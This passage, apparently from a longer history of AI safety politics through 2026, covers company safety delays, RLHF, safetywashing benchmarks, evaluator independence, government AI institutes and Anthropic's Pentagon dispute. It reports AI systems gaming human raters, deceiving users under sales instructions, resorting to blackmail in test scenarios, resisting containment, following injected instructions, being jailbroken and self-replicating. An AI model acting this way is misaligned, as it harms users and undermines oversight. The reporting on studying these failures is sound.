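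David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known advocates of caution, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

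On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, the process that worried Coxon.

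Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he delayed training it, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he delayed its release. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it in January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also promised to try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Amodei was asking lawmakers for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

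By then, much of the movement that Anthropic came from had turned against it. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

### Does it help to have a safety-minded company at the frontier?

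The movements in the earlier cases faced an army, an industry or a government with its own plans, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic became incumbents themselves. They depended on older incumbents, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for money and computing power, but none of these can choose a majority of the directors at either company. If the founders' aims changed, it was not because investors outvoted them. Goal displacement may describe such a change better than co-optation does. The closest earlier case is the Tennessee Valley Authority.

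Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the strategy has worked. He says Anthropic set out to start a "Race to the Top" by publishing its safety methods and showing that responsible practices are compatible with success. For example, he says that when a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take an interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he admits that there is a tension, because leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

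The scaling policy is his best evidence. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California and New York later required large developers to publish such frameworks. Mowshowitz, a severe critic, counts this as a success. Anthropic also kept its limits on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, although dropping them would have been easier.

But companies may copy each other's cheap safeguards more readily than expensive ones, and rivalry can also spread excuses for abandoning good practices. Anthropic said it had met its requirements for guarding against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost. Keeping its promise to stop if safety fell behind could have cost far more, and Anthropic withdrew that promise partly because others might not stop.

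Defenders also argue that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Anthropic's experience in 2022 seems to support them, because it held Claude back and the public got a powerful chatbot a few months later regardless. But that chatbot came from OpenAI, which was founded by people who worried about AI and wanted to make it safer. In 2024 Sutskever started another company, Safe Superintelligence. Each new company could claim to be more careful than the last, but most of them also added a competitor to the race. Nobody can say how much more slowly AI would have developed without these companies, but the difference is probably modest, because Google had large research teams and its own reasons to continue.

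Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for the computing power and infrastructure it has committed to lease. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing listed $417 billion in future leases. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the leases would take more than six years of revenue at that rate. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that several suppliers bought Anthropic's shares. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and bought about $1 billion of stock.

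The founders also have a personal financial stake. Each owned about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the charge of greed, but founders who plan to give money to good causes still have a reason to want more of it.

Fear of falling behind may now be a bigger obstacle to a longer pause at Anthropic than the need for revenue. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale and was taking in more cash than it spent. The sale brought in about $117 billion more, so Anthropic could probably afford to wait for longer than six weeks. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it plans to use its models to build better ones and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei wants a law to limit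 this process for everyone. Those positions are consistent if he believes that only a common rule can slow the race, as he argued in his autumn essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", but they also let the company continue until such a law exists.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when it announced its six-week delay. Investors may have approved of the caution, or taken it as a sign that the next model was very powerful. A short delay that pleased shareholders does not show what the company would do if safety required a long and expensive one.

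OpenAI has moved further from its early standards than Anthropic has. It gave up its freedom from the need for financial return and then its cap on profits, although state officials won back some of the non-profit's power. Anthropic always meant to build advanced AI, so its growth is consistent with its founding plan, but it has abandoned its early reluctance to speed up the field and its promise to stop unilaterally. The expense of large models explains much of the change at both companies, just as the price of rockets shaped the choices of the advocates of space settlement. Conviction explains some of it too, because Amodei and many of his staff appear to believe that the world would be more dangerous without Anthropic.

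Employees who share Coxon's fears still have to decide whether to stay. Interconnects argued in 2024 that making a popular AI system safer does more good than making a perfectly safe one that nobody uses, and that starting new companies takes too much time. On that view, Bengio's advice would leave the most powerful models to people who worry less. Safety-minded employees have so far mostly left one at a time, but the staff who brought Altman back in 2023 showed how much power employees have when nearly all of them threaten to leave together.

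## How AI safety research and its vocabulary changed inside industry

Before Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, he worked with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on a safety method that later helped turn language models into products. The method's history shows how safety research can become product engineering without anyone abandoning the research. Disputes soon followed over what counts as safety and who can check a company's safety claims.

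### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher next time. For many goals, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write a scoring rule that captures the goal. A capable system may satisfy a bad rule in a way its designers never wanted, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn its goal from people's choices. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

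Developers later adapted this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. The usual version has three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and contractors rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
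3. The first model practises on new requests. Training pushes it towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

If two answers score *a* and *b*, the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

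A language model without such training only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Early in 2022, OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a model trained with human feedback over GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained with much the same method. It followed instructions and refused some dangerous requests, and the public could use it without learning prompting tricks.

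Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that researchers had to get the simplest way of training on human judgement working before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a system whose output people cannot check. He also thought that companies would have found something similar anyway, and that cruder methods, such as imitating good examples, would have served them nearly as well.

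Critics replied that ChatGPT had set off a race, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback fixed the faults customers noticed without solving the deeper problem. Raters can only reward what looks right to them. The method's inventors knew this because one of their simulated robot hands had learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raise another objection, which they call "business alignment". Developers reduce human values to preferences, and then to preferences about commercial tasks such as summarising, copy-editing and completing code. People prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them also makes it more capable. This is one of several arguments that Ren and colleagues think nobody should trust without measurements, and their own measurements gave it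 some support.

A company's customers may also want something that harms the product's users. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight models by instructing them to sell products in simulated conversations, such as one with a diabetic asking about sugary supplements. When the instructions made revenue the only goal, six models deceived or endangered the user in 17 to 41 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the conversations, but human raters largely agreed with its scores. Safety training can therefore withstand commercial instructions, although most of these developers had not achieved this.

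Training with human feedback fits the milder agenda of 2015 well, since it made systems more useful and somewhat better behaved as they grew more capable. The stronger agenda was to learn to control a machine cleverer than people before building it. Human feedback was a first step towards that, and companies could sell it long before anyone had taken the remaining steps. Christiano's defence is persuasive about why safety researchers needed the method. His claim that it hardly changed the pace of development is harder to test, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT's release in 2022.

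### Which safety tests measured safety?

If the same training makes a model safer and more useful, a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, popularised the word "safetywashing" for this practice and tried to measure how far the field's benchmarks, or standard tests, allowed it.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the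 correlation between the two rankings. The correlation could range from −100 per cent for opposite rankings to 100 per cent for identical ones.

For comparison, tests of general ability correlated with the capability score or with one another at roughly two-thirds on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
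|---|---|---|
| Understanding long documents, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against another model | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
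| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. These included ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had helped to create. They also found almost the same trend in sycophancy among models with and without chat training, so human feedback cannot be the only reason models flatter people.

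The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with 70 per cent confidence, it is right 70 per cent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Suppose one model's confidence is always 60 per cent and it is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A second model's confidence is always 90 per cent, but it is right 80 per cent of the time. It is overconfident, yet it scores 0.17, because the score also improves with accuracy. A company could truthfully report that the second model had the better score, much as cigarette makers could truthfully report a lower tar rating.

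These correlations show that companies had an opportunity to mislead, but not how often they did so. Ren and colleagues give one example, in which Google DeepMind reported results on a set of bias questions that had a 77 per cent correlation with capability and that their designers had included only for comparison. Some of the overlap may also exist because newer models tended to have both more ability and more safety training. And a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties can improve as models grow, but conclude that safety researchers should then work on problems that growth will not solve.

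The models in that study are now well out of date, and later work has not found one stable relationship between capability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable models were generally safer on long computer tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), however, cites early signs from several other tests that more capable models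 can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave.

Wang and colleagues also found that three widely used agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. One benchmark had a badly flawed scoring rule. Models taking it judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models that could tell safe records from unsafe ones.

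Safety benchmarks may miss danger even when capability does not distort their scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only risks that researchers had already identified, and 79 per cent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Such rates ignore how often people make each kind of request. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. After adjusting for how common each kind of request was in real conversations, the paper estimated about 1 unsafe response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity.

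Ren and colleagues' advice to measure each benchmark's link with capability has therefore lasted better than their particular figures.

### "Safety case" and "red-teaming"

Engineers had been making reactors and aircraft safer for decades before AI developers adopted their terms, and some object to how developers use those terms. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that developers and AI safety organisations borrowed the language of safety engineering and weakened it, which would make the AI safety movement responsible for some of the co-option.

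In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This requires deciding first how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the practice of setting such limits to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, close to the risks of ordinary life, and a much lower target for designers. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and the public should decide, through its institutions, which to accept.

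Engineers can then turn a limit into a requirement for a part. Suppose a reactor without protection would overheat dangerously once every ten years. Under one widely used standard, a shutdown system at the third of four safety levels may fail at most once in 1,000 times it is needed. With that system, dangerous overheating should happen no more than once every 10,000 years.

Engineers set a safety target first, then use a safety case to show that a system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers reversed this order. Google DeepMind's safety framework described a target for resisting attacks that would be "set based on a safety case". Other proposals would have developers argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability.

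They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to provoke harmful answers from a model so that the developer can train it to refuse. This is useful, but it resembles an engineer's stress test more than a staged attack, and it reveals little about whether the company would notice a real attack.

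Defenders of the newer methods reply that the old ones do not fit a general-purpose model. Engineers can count how often a shutdown valve fails at its one job, but a language model can do many things, from drafting a contract to writing a computer virus, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Some hazards also come from people who deliberately look for weaknesses. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities, reasoning that a model which cannot help anyone make a weapon is safe in that respect wherever people use it. Safety engineers have also tried to adapt their own methods. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge one attempt, by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues in 2025, but object that it still sets no limit on risk.

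The reply works best for a model that a developer has not yet assigned a specific use. It works less well once a company sells the model to a hospital or an army, because the buyer has a definite task and can ask how often the system fails at it. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against specific requirements and would not certify a "generic" vehicle.

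Starr is also an awkward example to cite for keeping technologists out of such decisions, since he had worked to commercialise the technology whose risk limit he proposed. But he proposed a number that other people could dispute. Without such a number, a developer can decide both how much danger is acceptable and whether its model falls below that level. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when its scaling policy replaced tests fixed in advance with arguments by the company's own staff.

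A word's meaning can change without anyone intending to deceive, as happened with "nanotechnology" when chemists and officials defined it by size. Many AI researchers probably learned "red-teaming" from colleagues and never came across its older meaning. The research communities concerned with AI's harms have had little contact even with each other. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination. This separation may help explain why developers and their critics use the same words differently.

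### Who controls the people, the models and the chips

A researcher who doubts a company's claims about its own model needs a salary, access to the model and enough computing power to test those claims, and companies control much of all three.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI from outside had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had between 21 and 50. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Late in 2026, Anthropic moved more people to safety and security work than METR and Apollo together had employed in January.

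Companies also decide what outsiders may see. Most evaluators could send a model questions and read its answers, but could not examine its internal workings or training data. Those who tested a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they published. Some companies would not promise to keep the test questions out of later training, and training on those questions could make the next model look safer than it was.

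Computing power is harder to trace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That money pays for research and for training new models, but the figure does not show how much goes to safety. Gan assumes 5 per cent in the paper's model. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such a rule would require a definition of safety research, and a company could comply much more easily if the definition let it count all its work on human feedback.

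Access began to widen in September 2026, when Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside companies. Some recent incidents began well before a model was finished, so tests of the final version could not have caught them. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do the work itself. The argument is still sound, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

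On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside evaluation, according to Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators. Either source of money can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator paid by a company may want to keep the contract, and one that takes no payment still needs the company's permission to test its next model.

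More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. The signatories said that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators should have full control over what they write. A company could still pay for the evaluation itself. These conditions would rule out the arrangement at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after paying its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

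*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. For example, the head of one member organisation had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then run a charity's AI programme. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in the forum's detailed conflict-of-interest rules, which allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and don't cover recent employment or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister still works at the company he is assessing and offers him a job at four times his salary.

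METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges (2026), who quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with ties this close, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

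These are structural conflicts of interest, meaning that evaluators have reasons to be lenient whether or not they act on them. An accountant who lives with a client's finance director has such a conflict even if every figure in the audit is correct. Proving bias would require evidence such as a draft that an evaluator softened at a company's request, or a pattern of milder findings from evaluators who depended on the company. Kearns and colleagues came closer to that standard in their work on the sugar industry, because they could compare its report with the government's text line by line. Bak-Coleman calls the AI evaluations "clearly captured", but job histories and shared funders alone cannot prove that. Brundage and colleagues more cautiously write that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access.

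The shared backgrounds also have an innocent explanation. Few people knew how to test advanced AI, and many of those who did had learned at the companies or with grants from the same few donors. Excluding all of them would make evaluators more independent but less able to tell when a company was misleading them. A waiting period between jobs would exclude fewer people, and Brundage and colleagues recommend one for moves in either direction.

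They also discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy pay for evaluations, but do not choose between these because there is little evidence on how well each works. Any of these arrangements could stop a company from choosing and paying its own examiner. The examiner would still need the company's permission to see the model, unless a law required the company to grant access.

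## AI safety in national-security policy, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body to test advanced models and study their risks. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, but both could call on government experts in weapons and computer security. By mid-2025 both had new names and narrower remits. By October 2026 the director of national intelligence was in charge of American AI policy.

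### The institutes before 2025

Rishi Sunak's government launched Britain's AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park, building on a taskforce that had received £100 million. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set the aim of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Staff would test models for abilities that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, for effects on society, for weak safeguards, and for signs that people might lose control of the models. The government was now paying people to study loss of control, which had been the main worry of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

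The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It had much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The institute's strategy that year covered risks to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent training with human feedback, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

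The American institute was turning towards security before it was renamed. In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum on AI and national security that made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing. Biden wanted it to check whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or could do harm on their own. The next month the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its skills in biology, hacking and software development, but did not test it for discrimination. They also tried to get past its safeguards, and usually succeeded.

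### What changed with the names

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

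| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **New name** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| **Dropped** | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and individual rights as stated aims |
| **Kept** | Tests for help with weapons and cyber-attacks; research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with companies; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
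| **Expanded** | Criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Assessments of foreign models; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies |

Kyle said that the British institute's work would not change, and its later publications mostly support this. In April 2025 its researchers released RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself on to other computers. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research whose backers included Anthropic. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The institute also continued some study of effects on society, surveying people who used chatbots for emotional support.

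In Britain, the new name probably did more to protect the research than to redirect it. "Security" was easier to defend to a government that wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. Those who had wanted a public body to test AI for discrimination lost out. Whether that counts as co-optation depends on whose goals are the baseline, because early advocates of AI safety had said little about discrimination, while researchers in AI ethics considered it central.

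The American change was greater. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's research partners had received new instructions, which left out "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. CAISI then took on a commercial purpose that its predecessor lacked. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. When testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These are useful safety findings, but Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI was dominant.

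Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which seemed to leave little room for dangers that nobody had yet observed. But government testing survived under an administration that disliked the word "safety". *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October 2026. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had privately encouraged some oversight. The institute might well have closed if it had kept its old name and its interest in fairness, though nobody can prove this.

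### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security work, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

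Amodei explained the limits in a public statement in February 2026. He thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved, although he accepted that countries might one day need such weapons for defense. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and much of this might be legal.

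Amodei supported foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, so neither limit amounted to opposition to war or spying. The first limit applied an ordinary principle of AI safety, that people should not hand lethal decisions to a system they cannot rely on. The second concerned how a government might use a system that worked very well.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Officials argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto. They have a point, because voters can remove a government but not Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei worried that existing law permitted some of what he wanted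 to prevent, so a promise to obey it would not have been enough.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant to keep out products that an enemy might have tampered with, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Claude.

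### Two courts and two designations

The Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one designation, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's position on the use of AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

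On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not do security work that the department considered necessary and covered by its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

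Safety researchers should take note of this reasoning. Developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse certain requests. A customer cannot easily find all of these refusals, so a general who depends on a model has a fair reason to worry. But the same reasoning could apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse requests and then disagrees with the government about which requests the model should refuse.

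On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's arguments that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) concluded that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Unless the court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

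Losing the contract cost Anthropic little, since its full value was just over 1 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost more, because many large companies also work for the Pentagon, but it did not prevent Anthropic's share sale in November. A smaller developer with one large government contract would have found it much harder to refuse.

### The terms other developers accepted

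xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before Hegseth's deadline, according to Axios. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two concerns and that its contract dealt with both. After criticism from the public and his own staff, he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance. OpenAI published some of the terms.

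| | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | Permitted uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law |
| **Weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
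| **Technical control** | Not central to the dispute | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards and its security-cleared staff involved |

The clause on weapons is the weaker of the two. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's term largely repeats a rule the department had set for itself. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so the department cannot loosen the limit by changing its policy. It also argues that running the models itself gives it more practical control than a written ban would. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check because they have seen only part of the contract.

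The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies were ready to replace it. A limit set by one developer therefore protects the public only as long as its rivals keep a similar one. Anthropic's old promise to pause had the same problem. In Gamson's terms, Anthropic had acceptance without the advantage it wanted, then lost the acceptance too. The nearest parallel is Oppenheimer losing his security clearance, although Anthropic could go to court and still had other customers.

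### Trump's June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told military and intelligence agencies to obtain the most advanced models "without delay" and from several suppliers. They must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year.

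The memorandum replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Biden's guidance had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump gave officials 90 days to write new rules, including a classified annex. He also told Hegseth to revise the policy on autonomous weapons within the same period and review it every year. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, which does not resolve Amodei's objection about lawful surveillance. It also prohibits using AI to censor speech and makes commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties.

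Much of the vocabulary comes from AI safety research. Agencies must use systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritise research on these qualities. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct it. A researcher at Anthropic or the British institute could accept both definitions, and the research could help anyone who wants to keep control of AI.

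But early advocates asked whether humans could control machines cleverer than themselves, while Trump's officials worried at least as much about whether the government could control its suppliers. A model that always followed lawful orders would satisfy the memorandum, even if those orders included helping in a race to build its successor. The memorandum's definition of reliability also sets no maximum failure rate, an omission that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise in companies' safety frameworks.

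### The argument that democracies must lead

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set limits, but both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei had argued for this lead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then share the technology's benefits with countries that joined them.

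1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great military and economic power.
2. An authoritarian government would use that power worse than democracies would.
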